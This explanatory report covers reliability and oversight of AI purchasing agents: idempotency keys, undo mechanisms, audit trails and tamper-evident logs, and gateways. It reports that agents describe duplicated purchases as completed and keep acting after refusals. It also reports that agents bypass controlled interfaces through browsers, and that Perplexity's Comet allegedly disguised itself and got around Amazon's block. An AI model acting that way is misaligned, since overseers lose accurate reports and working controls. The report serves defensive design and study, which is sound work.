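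*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how well agents manage without such keys. Nine recent models carried out office tasks in simulated services that sometimes failed, over 25,930 runs. In the simplest failure, the action went through but the confirmation was lost. The six strongest models checked for the action before retrying, and duplicated it in 0.5% of runs. When the original request was slow, they checked, found nothing and tried again, and both requests went through in 56% of runs. When the network delivered a single request twice, the action was duplicated in 74% of runs.

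An agent that checks too early finds no order, whether the request has failed or is still on its way, and better reasoning can't help it tell which. Any agent that would eventually resend a failed order will therefore sometimes resend a slow one. Li proves that checking alone can't prevent duplicates unless the agent knows the longest time a request can take. Waiting helps, but it is slow. With delays of up to two hours, agents that waited an hour before checking got 84% of tasks exactly right and took an average of 50 minutes. When every service accepted keys, agents got 92% right in about a minute.

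Offering keys on every write cut the rate of duplicates from 28% to 4% across all the failures that could cause them. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first request or made up a new one for the retry. The application, rather than the model, should therefore create the key and reuse it for retries. The firm also can't rely on the agent to report a double purchase, because agents described the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

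Support from the service mattered just as much in *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. The agents completed 79% of tasks when nothing went wrong. When the researchers made confirmations disappear and had the software retry automatically, the agents correctly completed only 21% of the tasks they could otherwise do. Adding keys raised this to only 33%, because just three of the twelve workflows ran on services that recognised them. When all twelve did, the figure rose to 97%.

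### Sagas: undoing a task with several steps

An idempotency key protects one request, but many tasks need several, often at different companies. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses a similar problem in databases, where long operations held up others. It proposes splitting a long operation into a series of short transactions, so that other transactions can run between them. The system guarantees that either the whole series finishes or compensating transactions make up for the part that did.

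Suppose the agent has to get new toner installed:

| Step | Action | Compensating action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | reserve $180 of the weekly budget | release the $180 |
| 2 | order the toner from Northside | cancel the order |
| 3 | book a technician | cancel the booking |

If no technician is available, the program cancels the toner order and then releases the money, working backwards from the last completed step. A cancellation can get lost like any other message, so it needs an idempotency key too. Other programs can also act on the half-finished state. For example, another agent may see that toner is on order and decide not to buy any, just before the first agent cancels. If a step can't be reversed, such as e-mailing the whole office about the new toner, the developer should put it last.

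Several research systems have ways to undo a language model's actions. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM has a model write the compensating actions when it plans the task, and STRATUS keeps a stack of completed actions that an "undo agent" can reverse. *POLAR* works out the recovery steps before an action runs, so a person can inspect them before approving the action.

Sagas work best when each step happens either completely or not at all. Sah and colleagues also interrupted single operations halfway through, for example leaving a database update partly applied. Neither retrying nor idempotency keys recovered any of these tasks. Checking the state before retrying recovered 26%, all from one of the four workflows, where the service showed what it had already done and let the agent continue from there. The team left sagas out of the comparison because the services had no registered reverse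 actions, and many real services also lack them.

### Software that reverses a model's actions

GoEX was an early attempt to build undo into the software that runs a model's actions. Patil and colleagues argue that people often find it easier to judge a result than to review code in advance. In their design, the model acts first, and the user then looks at the outcome and keeps or reverses it.

For databases, GoEX offers two ways to undo a change. One leaves the change uncommitted until the user decides, which guarantees a clean reversal but can keep other users waiting. The other commits at once and has the model write a reverse operation, which GoEX first tests on a small imitation of the database. This avoids the waiting but relies on the model getting the reverse operation right. For web services, GoEX keeps a table of reverse calls and whether they worked. The team accepts that a new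 reverse call may fail, and describes the policy as letting the model be wrong at most once. Even one failure could be costly if the call spends money. Nothing can reverse a sent e-mail, so GoEX instead limits which accounts the model can use. The paper doesn't measure how often GoEX's reversals succeed.

Waghmare and Sufi's tests found that reversing an agent's actions can also destroy other people's work. In one test, an agent edited a file and then someone else changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased both edits in all four versions of the test. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, the merge made no change and left the conflict for a person to resolve. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created made the database look exactly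 as it had before, but also deleted a row that someone else had since added. The researchers chose these cases to find weaknesses, so the results don't show how often reversals fail in practice.

Developers can also rewind the agent itself. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns an agent's working memory and files to an earlier checkpoint, and keeps notes on the failed attempt so that the agent can try something else. This doesn't undo what the agent has already done through outside services. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that a restored agent tends to write slightly different requests the second time. A payment service may then treat a repeated payment as a new one and charge the firm twice. To prevent this, the software has to record every outside action and replay the recorded result instead of sending the request again. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey had any rollback mechanism.

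Services could make this easier by stating what they can undo. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that every API call return an "undo context" with instructions and a deadline for reversing the call. If Northside accepts cancellations until 5 p.m. but its courier only until 3 p.m., the firm would receive the 3 p.m. deadline. A gateway could then alert the manager in time to cancel. Until APIs provide this, the firm would have to look up each supplier's terms itself.

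### Chargebacks

Payment systems have dealt with mistaken and disputed transactions for decades. Section 1666 of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* gives US credit-card customers the right to dispute billing errors, including charges they didn't make, wrong amounts, and goods that didn't arrive as agreed. The customer must complain in writing within 60 days of the lender sending the statement. The lender must acknowledge the complaint within 30 days, and must correct the bill or explain why it is right within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. It can't try to collect the disputed amount until it has done so.

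This law covers consumer credit, so it would protect someone with a personal shopping agent but not the purchasing firm. It also might not help with toner for the wrong printer, since Northside delivered what the agent ordered.

The card networks have their own dispute rules, which cover business cards too. If the firm tells its card issuer that the toner never came, the issuer can start a chargeback to take the $180 back from Northside's acquirer, which then takes it from Northside. Northside can accept this or send evidence, such as a delivery record or the firm's signed mandate. If the two sides still disagree, the network decides the dispute. Buyers often have about four months to start a dispute, far longer than an order can practically be held.

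### Why some payments are final

Other payment systems are designed so that nobody can take a payment back. International regulators require this in the Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures, which apply to all systemically important payment systems, according to the BIS's *Final version of the Principles for financial market infrastructures*. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Standards for Central Counterparties* (2012), which contains Australia's version of the rule, defines final settlement as an "irrevocable and unconditional" transfer, which should happen by the end of the agreed day.

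Finality protects the payee, because Northside can ship the toner knowing that the money is its own. It also protects everyone Northside then pays. Suppose the firm's bank collapsed in the afternoon and its liquidator could cancel the payments the bank had made that morning. Northside might already have used the money for wages, and its employees might have spent them. Each cancelled payment could leave someone else unable to pay, and banks that feared this would stop accepting payments from any bank that looked weak.

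A card chargeback is a compensating action: it moves money back to the buyer while the original settlement between the banks stands. A payment system can therefore make transfers final and still give buyers a remedy, as long as someone is obliged to return the money and has the money to do so.

Instant payments leave much less time to prevent a mistake. On FedNow, the US central bank's instant payment service, the money arrives within seconds and the transfer is final. Payments made through x402 are also final once the blockchain has confirmed them. A thief can move the money on before anyone at the firm has read the notification. Any hold therefore has to come before the payment, in the firm's gateway or at its bank. Since 2024, UK law has let banks delay a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The firm could also pay into escrow, where a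 third party keeps the money until the goods arrive, but the fee would be hard to justify for a small order such as a box of paper.

### Abuse of reversal and who bears the loss

Buyers can misuse a right to reverse payments. A dishonest customer can receive the toner and then claim that it never came. Merchants call this friendly fraud. Shopping agents give the customer another excuse, which is that the agent misunderstood. Agents could also make it easy to file disputes in large numbers.

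Merchants have good reason to resist generous refunds. If Northside earns $18 on a $180 toner set, losing both the toner and the payment costs it $162, before any dispute fee. It would need the profit from nine other sales to cover that loss. It might respond by refusing agents' orders, raising prices or charging for returns. Free cancellation can also be abused. A rival's agent could order all of Northside's stock every morning and cancel just before the deadline, leaving nothing for real customers. Northside could prevent this by limiting how many orders each account can cancel, or by charging a small fee after the first few cancellations.

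Chan and colleagues point out that a rollback mechanism only makes reversal possible, and someone must still decide when to use it. It is sensible for the loss to fall on whoever could most easily have prevented it. If Northside booked an order twice despite receiving the same idempotency key both times, it should refund the second order. If AgentCo's software created a new key for the retry, AgentCo should pay. If the manager ignored a clear notice during a 24-hour hold, the firm has a weak claim against Northside or AgentCo.

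This is harder to apply to individuals, who can't easily judge how reliable an agent is. Refunding them for every mistake would give them little reason to set sensible limits, but refunding nothing would give AgentCo little reason to improve its agent. The UK has compromised on a related problem. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse up to £85,000 to most consumers whom fraudsters trick into sending a domestic bank transfer, though the customer may have to bear the first £100. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, which gives the receiving bank a reason to look for fraudsters among its own customers. The scheme was written for deceived people, and it is unclear whether it would cover someone whose agent was deceived.

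## Recording what agents do for later audit

Deciding who pays for a bad order requires evidence. If the firm wanted one delivery of paper and got two, someone has to find out whether the agent ordered twice, AgentCo's software retried a slow request, or Northside booked one order twice. Every system that handles the order can have an audit hook, which is a point in an interface that emits a record others can check later.

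### What the record of one order should contain

For the $145 paper order, a useful record has eight fields:

| Field | Value | Who has first-hand evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Principal | the firm, through its manager | the firm's login system |
| Agent | the purchasing agent, run by AgentCo | AgentCo (others have only the credential it used) |
| Authority | token "purchasing-481" | the gateway |
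| Arguments | Northside, paper, $145, office-2 | AgentCo, the MCP server, and the gateway if it reads the body |
| Rule | version 12: orders from $100 need approval | the MCP server |
| Decision | the manager approved | the MCP server |
| Outcome | an order number, then a delivery and a payment | Northside, the bank, and whoever opens the box |
| Time | 10:00:04 | each party, by its own clock |

No single party can fill in the whole table. The bank has the payee, amount and time, while Northside has the order but not the rule that allowed it.

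The record should include the version of the rule because rules change. If the firm raised its $200 cap to $500 for an office move and then restored it, an auditor who compared a $450 order from the move with the current cap would wrongly conclude that the gateway had failed. The authority field should contain the token's identifier, not the token itself, because anyone who can read the log could use the token to spend. The log should also include refused calls. Ten refused orders for gift cards cost the firm nothing, but they may be the first sign that a supplier's page contains planted instructions.

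These fields don't explain why the agent placed an order. If Northside lied about its stock, the record still shows an ordinary $180 purchase. Usually only AgentCo has the pages and messages that the model read.

### Following the order from system to system

Each system writes its own log, so the firm needs a way to find the entries that belong to the same order. W3C Trace Context, a standard from the body that maintains the web's common formats, does this with a short label that travels with each request. Some MCP developers already used it, and the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol fixes the names of its fields in MCP messages. The main field, traceparent, looks like this:

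00-7c1e09d4b2a84f5e9a3360d1f8e2c57b-a1f03c5e7d92b846-01

The first two digits give the format's version. The long number is the trace ID, which stays the same for the whole task. The shorter number identifies the step that sent the request, and the last two digits show whether the sender may have recorded that step. Each system keeps the trace ID, makes up a new number for its own step, and passes that number on:

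| System | Trace ID | Its own step | Step before it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentCo's application | 7c1e… | a1f0… | none |
| Gateway | 7c1e… | 52bd… | a1f0… |
| MCP server | 7c1e… | e907… | 52bd… |
| Northside's API | 7c1e… | 3c6a… | e907… |

Software that collects the four entries can arrange them as a tree, with each step under the one that caused it. This works only if every system passes the label on and Northside agrees to share its entry.

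Trace IDs are unsigned, so they don't prove that a trace is truthful. A hijacked application could start a new trace for a gift-card order, so that the order doesn't appear beside the web page that prompted it. It could also copy the trace ID of a purchase that the manager approved. *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation* (Abak, 2026), a proposal about records of instructions to agents, states that matching identifiers and hashes show only that two records correspond, not which event came first or whether either record is true.

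Developers built tracing to find slow or broken software, and some common tracing practices don't suit an audit. To save money, many companies keep only a sample of their traces. Keeping 1% is enough to find a slow server, but it would lose the records of 99 of every 100 orders. A trace field called baggage carries any extra information the sender adds, and systems may forward it to outside companies, so the firm shouldn't put an employee's name there.

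MCP also has its own logging feature, which servers use to send messages about their work to the client, but the July version deprecates it. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, remote servers should instead use OpenTelemetry, a widely used set of open formats and tools for collecting traces and logs, and local servers can write to their standard error output. The old feature will keep working for at least a year, but a server may now send log messages only for requests that ask for them. The feature was never a good audit trail, because a compromised client could leave that request out.

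OpenTelemetry gives developers a common way to collect records, but a firm still has to make sure the records include the authority and the rule. The March 2026 roadmap for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) listed audit trails first among the problems that large companies run into. The maintainers called this group of problems the least defined of their four priorities and asked the affected companies to help define it. They expected most of the work to become optional extensions, so a firm can't assume that every MCP server will produce the same audit record.

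### Making changes to a log visible

An employee who wants to hide a purchase could edit the log afterwards. A hash chain makes this detectable. The gateway hashes each record together with the previous result, just as remote attestation does with pieces of software:

*h*₀ = 0

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(*record*ᵢ))

If someone changes the amount in record 3, *h*₃ changes, and so does every later hash. But someone who controls the whole log can change record 3 and then recalculate the rest of the chain. They can also cut off the last ten records, leaving a shorter but valid chain. The firm therefore has to give the latest hash to someone outside its control, such as its auditor, at regular intervals. An edit to anything before the last handover will then produce a mismatch.

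Checking one old record against the latest hash takes the hash of every record since, which could be a million of them. A Merkle tree needs far fewer. The log hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until one hash is left, called the root. Suppose the log has eight records and Northside wants to check that the third, its paper order, is there. Writing *a*ᵢ for the hash of record *i*, the log's operator sends Northside three hashes:

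- *a*₄
- *b* = H(*a*₁ ‖ *a*₂)
- *c*, the combined hash of records 5 to 8

Northside computes *a*₃ from its own copy of the order and then calculates

*root* = H(H(*b* ‖ H(*a*₃ ‖ *a*₄)) ‖ *c*)

If the result equals the root that the auditor holds, this inclusion proof shows that the order is in the log. Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of records it can hold and adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of *n* records needs about log₂(*n*) hashes. For a million records that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. Northside can check its order the same way, without reading what the firm bought elsewhere. A similar short proof shows that today's tree contains all of yesterday's records, unchanged and in the same order.

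The best-known system of this kind is Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs that outsiders use to find web certificates that should not have been issued. In 2011, attackers broke into a Dutch company, DigiNotar, and issued themselves certificates for Google's websites. Google engineers then designed logs in which anyone can look up the certificates issued for a domain. In 2015, Google used the logs to discover that Symantec had issued certificates for google.com without permission.

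A dishonest log operator could still show one tree to the firm and a different one to the auditor, with valid proofs for both. The firm and the auditor can catch this by comparing the roots they received, which is called gossip. Zhou (2026) points out in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* that Certificate Transparency needed no new cryptography, since Merkle trees and gossip protocols were already well known.

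### Actions that nobody recorded

A Merkle tree can show that nobody altered a record after it entered the log, but not that the record was true when it entered or that every order was logged. If the agent buys toner in a browser with a saved card, the gateway's log will omit the purchase and still pass the Merkle tree's checks.

Certificate Transparency deals with omission by making unlogged certificates nearly useless. A log gives the certificate's issuer a signed promise to include it, and the main browsers reject public certificates without such promises. Northside could likewise refuse any order from the firm's account that lacks a signed log receipt. But Northside would lose sales, and the firm would need the same agreement with every supplier.

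The firm can also compare its log with records that the agent's side doesn't write. If the gateway's log has 40 orders for the week and the card statement has 42 payments, two purchases need an explanation. When there are too many payments to check them all, an auditor can take a random sample of *n* and look for a matching order for each. If a share *u* of the payments has no match, the chance that the sample misses all of them is (1 − *u*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident after a clean sample, the auditor sets this equal to 0.05, which gives

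*u* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an auditor picks 100 payments at random from the bank's records and finds all of them in the agent's log, the auditor can be 95% confident that the log is missing fewer than 3% of payments. This works for payments because the bank keeps its own record of each one. If an agent copies a customer list through an unrecorded route, there may be no second record to compare with the log.

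Zhou uses the same formula to check which model an operator ran. The auditor reruns a sample of recorded inputs on the declared model and looks for outputs that differ too much from the originals. Models don't always give the same answer twice, and the amount of variation differed 5.8-fold among the nine models Zhou tested, so the check is much more sensitive for some models than for others.

### Signed receipts from the gateway

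An agent's own account of what it did is poor evidence, because a hijacked agent can give a false one. In *Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)*, Michalak (2026) proposes that the gateway produce the evidence instead. The gateway runs in a separate process and holds a signing key that the agent can't reach. For each call, it checks the agent's signed permissions, decides whether to allow the call, and signs a receipt before forwarding or refusing it. The receipt includes a hash of the policy in force, the tool, the session and the decision. The gateway can also add the receipt to a public or shared transparency log.

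The same program makes the decision and signs the receipt, so the firm doesn't rely on a separate logging system that might fail unnoticed. The receipt covers refusals as well as permissions. For a purchase, it should also include a hash of the arguments, since permission to call place_order could apply to many orders. Michalak's draft lists bypass as a threat and suggests checking all of an agent's outgoing network traffic, not only its MCP calls.

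A receipt for a permitted order proves that the gateway permitted it, but not that the order reached Northside, because the connection may have broken in between. Abak examines this problem for instructions that stop or restrict an agent. Deciding to stop the agent, sending the instruction, receiving it, applying it and seeing the agent stop are separate facts, and evidence for one doesn't establish the next. Suppose the firm revokes its agent's access and notifies AgentCo, the gateway and all three suppliers. If only AgentCo and the gateway confirm, the firm has evidence for two of the five recipients. A supplier that hasn't replied may have missed the message, or its reply may have been lost. The firm should record "no confirmation by 10:15", which it observed, rather than "failed" or "stopped". Stopping the agent, even when confirmed, doesn't recall orders that have already been sent.

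Abak also sets a demanding test for independent evidence. A record fails if the party whose claim it supports can rewrite it, even if the record has a different key or comes from a program with a different name. If AgentCo runs the agent, the gateway and the log, three matching entries are no stronger evidence than AgentCo's own statement.

One remedy is for both sides of an exchange to sign the record of it. Zhou built a hash-chained ledger on this principle and tested it on groups of 5 to 20 agents. The added checks took less than 0.02% of the running time in total, because calls to language models are much slower. The system detected all seven of Zhou's main attack scenarios as they happened, with no false alarms. With planted instructions, however, the ledger only helped to trace afterwards where the harmful text had entered.

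None of this is a standard yet. Michalak and Abak each published an individual Internet-Draft. Anyone can submit one to the IETF, and the IETF doesn't endorse it by publishing it. Drafts last at most six months unless their authors renew them. Michalak's April version expired on 16 October 2026, and Abak's September version will expire on 8 March 2027.

### How US regulators link orders across firms

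A stock order often passes through several firms before it reaches an exchange, and US regulators have spent years building one record of the whole path. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes how regulators sent brokers questionnaires on blue paper, later replaced them with electronic requests, and added separate audit trails for different markets. Combining these records was slow and prone to error. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which they reported as complete in July 2024.

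The CAT doesn't need one ID to travel with the order. Each firm uses its own order number and reports the handover to the next firm. The central database then joins the reports in what the SEC calls a "daisy chain":

| Reporter | Event | Order numbers in the report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broker A | receives a customer's order | A-17 |
| Broker A | sends it to Broker B | A-17, R-5 |
| Broker B | receives it from Broker A | R-5, B-88 |
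| Broker B | sends it to an exchange | B-88, R-9 |
| Exchange | receives and executes it | R-9, X-301 |

The database gives all five events the same ID. Both sides report each handover, so if Broker B files nothing, the database still has Broker A's unmatched report of sending R-5. The purchasing firm could detect missing reports in the same way if its gateway reported orders sent and Northside reported orders received.

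The CAT has cost far more than planned. The SEC estimated in 2016 that running it would cost about $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million. The plan allowed for 14.6 trillion records a year, but there was much more trading than expected, and the CAT received 154 trillion events in 2024. At that volume, the 2025 budget is about $1.60 per million events, so the expense comes from collecting nearly everything. The 2026 budget is about $156 million, after the SEC relaxed some requirements. regalert.today's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026) lists further savings approved in March, including permission to delete data older than three years.

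The original plan also called for investors' names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers. The SEC dropped these requirements in stages from 2020, and in January 2026 it allowed the operators to delete the personal data already collected. Regulators can still use a coded ID to follow one customer across several brokers, but they have to ask a broker for the customer's identity. The American Securities Association, a trade group that leads the opposition, wants those identifiers removed too. Randall (2026), in *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT*, reports that the group pointed to an investigation into leaked SEC case files as proof of the risk.

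Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, reports that on 20 November the SEC proposed to run the CAT itself with money from Congress, while brokers and exchanges would go on reporting much the same data. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The proposal would also require most firms' clocks to stay within 50 milliseconds of official time. The purchasing firm doesn't need that much precision, but if its gateway's clock runs two minutes ahead of Northside's, the combined log will show Northside receiving orders before the agent sent them.

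No equivalent of the SEC oversees agents' purchases. The law requires brokers to report to the CAT, but Northside has no duty to report paper orders to any audit database. A more realistic goal for the firm is a contract that lets it request matching records from each supplier.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will require some companies to keep logs for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, but these duties don't apply yet. Developers will have to build such systems to record events automatically. Both the developer and the organisation using the system will have to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law says otherwise.

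These rules were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. It took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts.

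An agent that buys paper isn't high-risk under these categories, so the Act won't require the firm to log the agent's orders even then. If the firm used a similar agent to rank job applicants, it would have to keep logs from December 2027. The Act specifies what the logs should make possible, such as spotting risks and monitoring how the system works, but for most systems it doesn't list the fields they must contain, so a company could keep a large log for six months and still be unable to tell which rule allowed a particular action.

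### How long to keep records, and who may read them

Keeping records for longer helps with problems that surface late. Card disputes often arrive within about four months, but a contract claim can arrive years later. However, the records can harm people if they leak or an employer misuses them. For example, an order for a back support delivered to an employee's home suggests a health problem. The model's full inputs are even riskier to keep, because they may include private e-mails that the agent read while looking for an order number.

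The firm can therefore keep different parts for different periods. It might delete the model's inputs after six months, keep the order records for as long as tax and contract law require, and keep the hashes indefinitely. It can also follow the CAT's example by replacing employees' names with codes and keeping the list of names in a separate system that few people can open.

EU privacy law gives people a right to have their data erased in many cases, which seems to conflict with keeping a log that nobody can alter. Storing only hashes in the log and the contents elsewhere, as Zhou's ledger does, mostly avoids the conflict. As with AP2's basket hashes, someone could still guess a short record, such as an address, so the firm should add a long random value to each record before hashing it. After the firm deletes the record and its random value, the tree still verifies and nobody can recover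 the address from the remaining hash, but nobody can use that hash to settle a dispute about the order either.

Access to the log should be limited. The purchasing agent's credentials should let it add records only through the gateway, and never edit or delete them. An auditor rarely needs employees' names, and a supplier needs proof only of its own orders. The system should also record who reads the log, because an employee looking up a colleague's purchases leaves no other trace. Once a dispute begins, the firm has to stop deleting records of the orders involved, or it could wait for inconvenient evidence to expire.

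## When agents do not go through the controlled interface

If the card statement lists two purchases that are missing from the gateway's log, the agent probably made them by another route. The $200 limit may have worked on all 40 orders in the log and had no effect on those two. The gateway's value to the firm therefore depends on how much of the possible harm passes through it, and on what happens to the orders it refuses.

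### Other ways to place an order

The most obvious alternative to the controlled interface is a website built for people. An agent with a browser can click through Northside's web shop as an employee would, and the firm's rules for place_order don't apply there. An agent that can run code is harder to contain, because a program can contact other computers unless the network blocks it. A general tool for running code also has no "amount" field for a gateway to check. Some services lack the controls, such as the MCP servers that accept calls from anyone. Buying on account or paying from a cryptocurrency wallet also avoids the limits on the firm's card.

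The firm's best response depends on why the agent left the gateway. The manager might have given it a browser for convenience, because Northside's API doesn't list a particular toner. In that case, the firm can ask Northside to add the toner. But AgentCo might build its whole product around a browser because it then works with every shop from the first day, and AgentCo doesn't have to negotiate with any of them. The firm can change that commercial choice only by taking its business elsewhere.

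An agent can also bypass the controlled interface without anyone intending it. If the gateway refuses a $450 toner order, the agent still has to get toner and may try the web shop next. In Chen's live trial, some models kept submitting proposals after a refusal, though they had no other way to reach the database. A refusal that tells the agent to stop and ask the manager may help, but a model can ignore that instruction.

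Deliberate evasion involves someone who knows about the control and sets out to avoid it, such as a dishonest buyer or an attacker who has taken over the agent. The bank's record may show the same $450 payment to Northside in all of these cases, so the firm would need AgentCo's records to find out what happened.

### How much a control reduces harm

Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up. Suppose a share *c* of it passes through the controlled interface, the control stops a share *e* of that, and a share *d* of what it stops moves to another route and happens anyway. Then

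*net reduction* = *ce*(1 − *d*)

If *c* is 0.6, *e* is 0.9 and *d* is 0.5, the control stops 54% of the harm at the interface, but half of that reappears elsewhere, so total harm falls by 27%. Changing one or two of the numbers shows where more work would pay off:

| Change | *c* | *e* | *d* | Net reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| starting point | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 27% |
| the control never fails | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 30% |
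| more of the harm passes through it | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 36% |
| less of the harm moves elsewhere | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 40.5% |
| a stricter control drives some users away | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 24% |

Making the control perfect adds only three percentage points. Making it stricter can backfire if managers tire of refusals and let their agents use a browser instead, as in the last row.

The formula assumes that harm is equally bad wherever it happens. But the other route may have no log, delay or refund, so displaced harm could be worse. If it is *k* times as bad, the net reduction becomes *ce*(1 − *kd*). With *k* at 1.5, the 27% reduction falls to 13.5%, and if *kd* is greater than 1, the control increases total harm.

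Nobody has measured *d* for AI agents, but payment cards show that it can be large. In October 2015, the US card networks began making shops without chip readers pay for counterfeit fraud that a reader would have prevented. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Federal Reserve, 2018) found that fraud on in-person card payments fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while fraud on remote payments rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Online shopping was also growing, so the chips can't explain the whole rise in remote fraud.

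### Why the riskiest agents may be the least covered

Controlled interfaces tend to cover the most dangerous agents least, because careful firms install gateways and fraudsters don't. Suppose there are 1,000 equally active agents. The 900 careful ones send 95% of their actions through controlled interfaces, and the 100 reckless or hostile ones send 20%, so 87.5% of all actions pass through a control. But if the 100 account for 80% of the expected harm, coverage weighted by harm, *c*, is only 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.35.

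The hostile agents are also more likely to move after a refusal. If *d* is 0.1 for the careful agents and 0.9 for the hostile ones, and *e* is 0.9 for both, the controls reduce total harm by about 17%. More than 15 of those 17 percentage points come from preventing accidents among the careful agents.

Chan and colleagues similarly write that obstacles such as unreliable agents and a lack of oversight or recourse may hold back beneficial uses, but may matter much less to a motivated malicious actor. A control works better against such actors if they can't bypass it. For example, if Northside caps the firm's account at $200 an order, the cap can apply to orders from both the API and the web shop.

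### Separate channels for agents

Services could also try to attract agents to the controlled route. Chan and colleagues propose "agent channels", which separate a service's agent traffic from its other traffic. A channel could be a special interface or protocol, or part of the network itself, such as a block of internet addresses reserved for agents. Hospitals and payment companies already isolate some of their systems, and home routers offer guest networks that restrict unfamiliar devices.

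Such a separation would let Northside close the agent channel in an emergency while people went on shopping. The proposal's example of an emergency is a "worm", a piece of text or an image that makes each agent that reads it pass it on to other agents. Northside could also require an ID from agents that use the channel and let them undo orders. An interface without web pages would give attackers fewer places to hide instructions, although they could still put them in ordinary text.

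To bring agents into the channel, a service would make the channel faster and simpler to use than its website, allow more requests through it, and limit how fast anyone can use the website. The service could also treat any visitor who clicks faster than a person as an agent and restrict what that visitor can do. Chan and colleagues note that this would create a kind of agent channel without a new interface. They consider CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from software, unreliable for identifying agents.

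A rate limit of one page every few seconds would slow a crawler that copies a million pages, but it would barely affect the purchasing agent, which places only 40 orders a week. Website limits tight enough to affect the purchasing agent would also affect the office manager, so Northside would have to give the agent another reason to use the controlled interface, such as a lower price or a longer cancellation period.

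When Chan and colleagues published the proposal in January 2025, agents had trouble with websites designed for people, so developers had a reason to want something easier. They warned that this might soon change and that it could then be urgent to encourage the use of agent channels. On WebArena, a 2023 benchmark of tasks on imitation websites, the best agent built on GPT-4 completed about 14% of the tasks, compared with 78% for people. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4, since replaced by newer models, completed 92.8% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web using only screenshots of real websites. It also completed 75.0% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a test of general computer use on which people score 72.4%.

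So most agents no longer need a special channel. These benchmarks don't measure whether a shop can keep agents out if it wants to, but on a site that lets them in, the channel has to compete on cost and reliability. It still has an advantage there because it takes fewer steps than working through a website page by page. If an order on the website takes 20 steps and each succeeds 99.5% of the time, about 90% of orders go through without an error. With an API that needs two such steps, about 99% would.

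Chan and colleagues identify two further problems with channels. If few agents use them, monitoring will miss incidents and an emergency closure will leave most agents running. Other software may also use the channels, but this matters less because the same rules would apply to it.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have disputed for a year whether an agent may use a shop's website against the shop's wishes. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional Assistant that can search Amazon's store and buy things through the user's account.

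In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter giving Amazon's side, the company's lawyer Kaba (2025) writes that in November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself, and agreed to stop. According to the letter, Amazon found Comet shopping in customers' accounts in August 2025 while presenting itself as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent and blocked it when Perplexity refused. Kaba alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version that got around the block.

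Kaba argues that if agents hide, Amazon can't monitor them or manage security risks, and cites reports that attackers could hijack Comet with planted text. In the letter, Kaba also complains that Comet may not choose the best price or delivery method. In a public statement, Amazon adds that shopping agents should respect a service's decision about whether to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants.

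Perplexity presents the matter as the customer's choice. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) quotes its reply that Comet stores login details only on the user's device, and that Amazon is more interested in showing people advertisements. The dispute then went to court:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| November 2025 | Amazon sues under federal and Californian computer crime laws |
| 9 March 2026 | a district judge orders Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems |
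| Mid-March 2026 | an appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, pauses the order |
| 4 August 2026 | the Ninth Circuit cancels the order and returns the case to the district court |
| 10 September 2026 | the Ninth Circuit rejects another attempt by Amazon to bar Comet |
| 21 September 2026 | Amazon files an amended complaint |

The district judge, Maxine Chesney, relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which a company kept using Facebook's systems after Facebook told it to stop. According to Jones Day (2026), Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had done much the same, and also ordered it to destroy the Amazon data its agents had collected. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the appeals court paused the order before it took effect.

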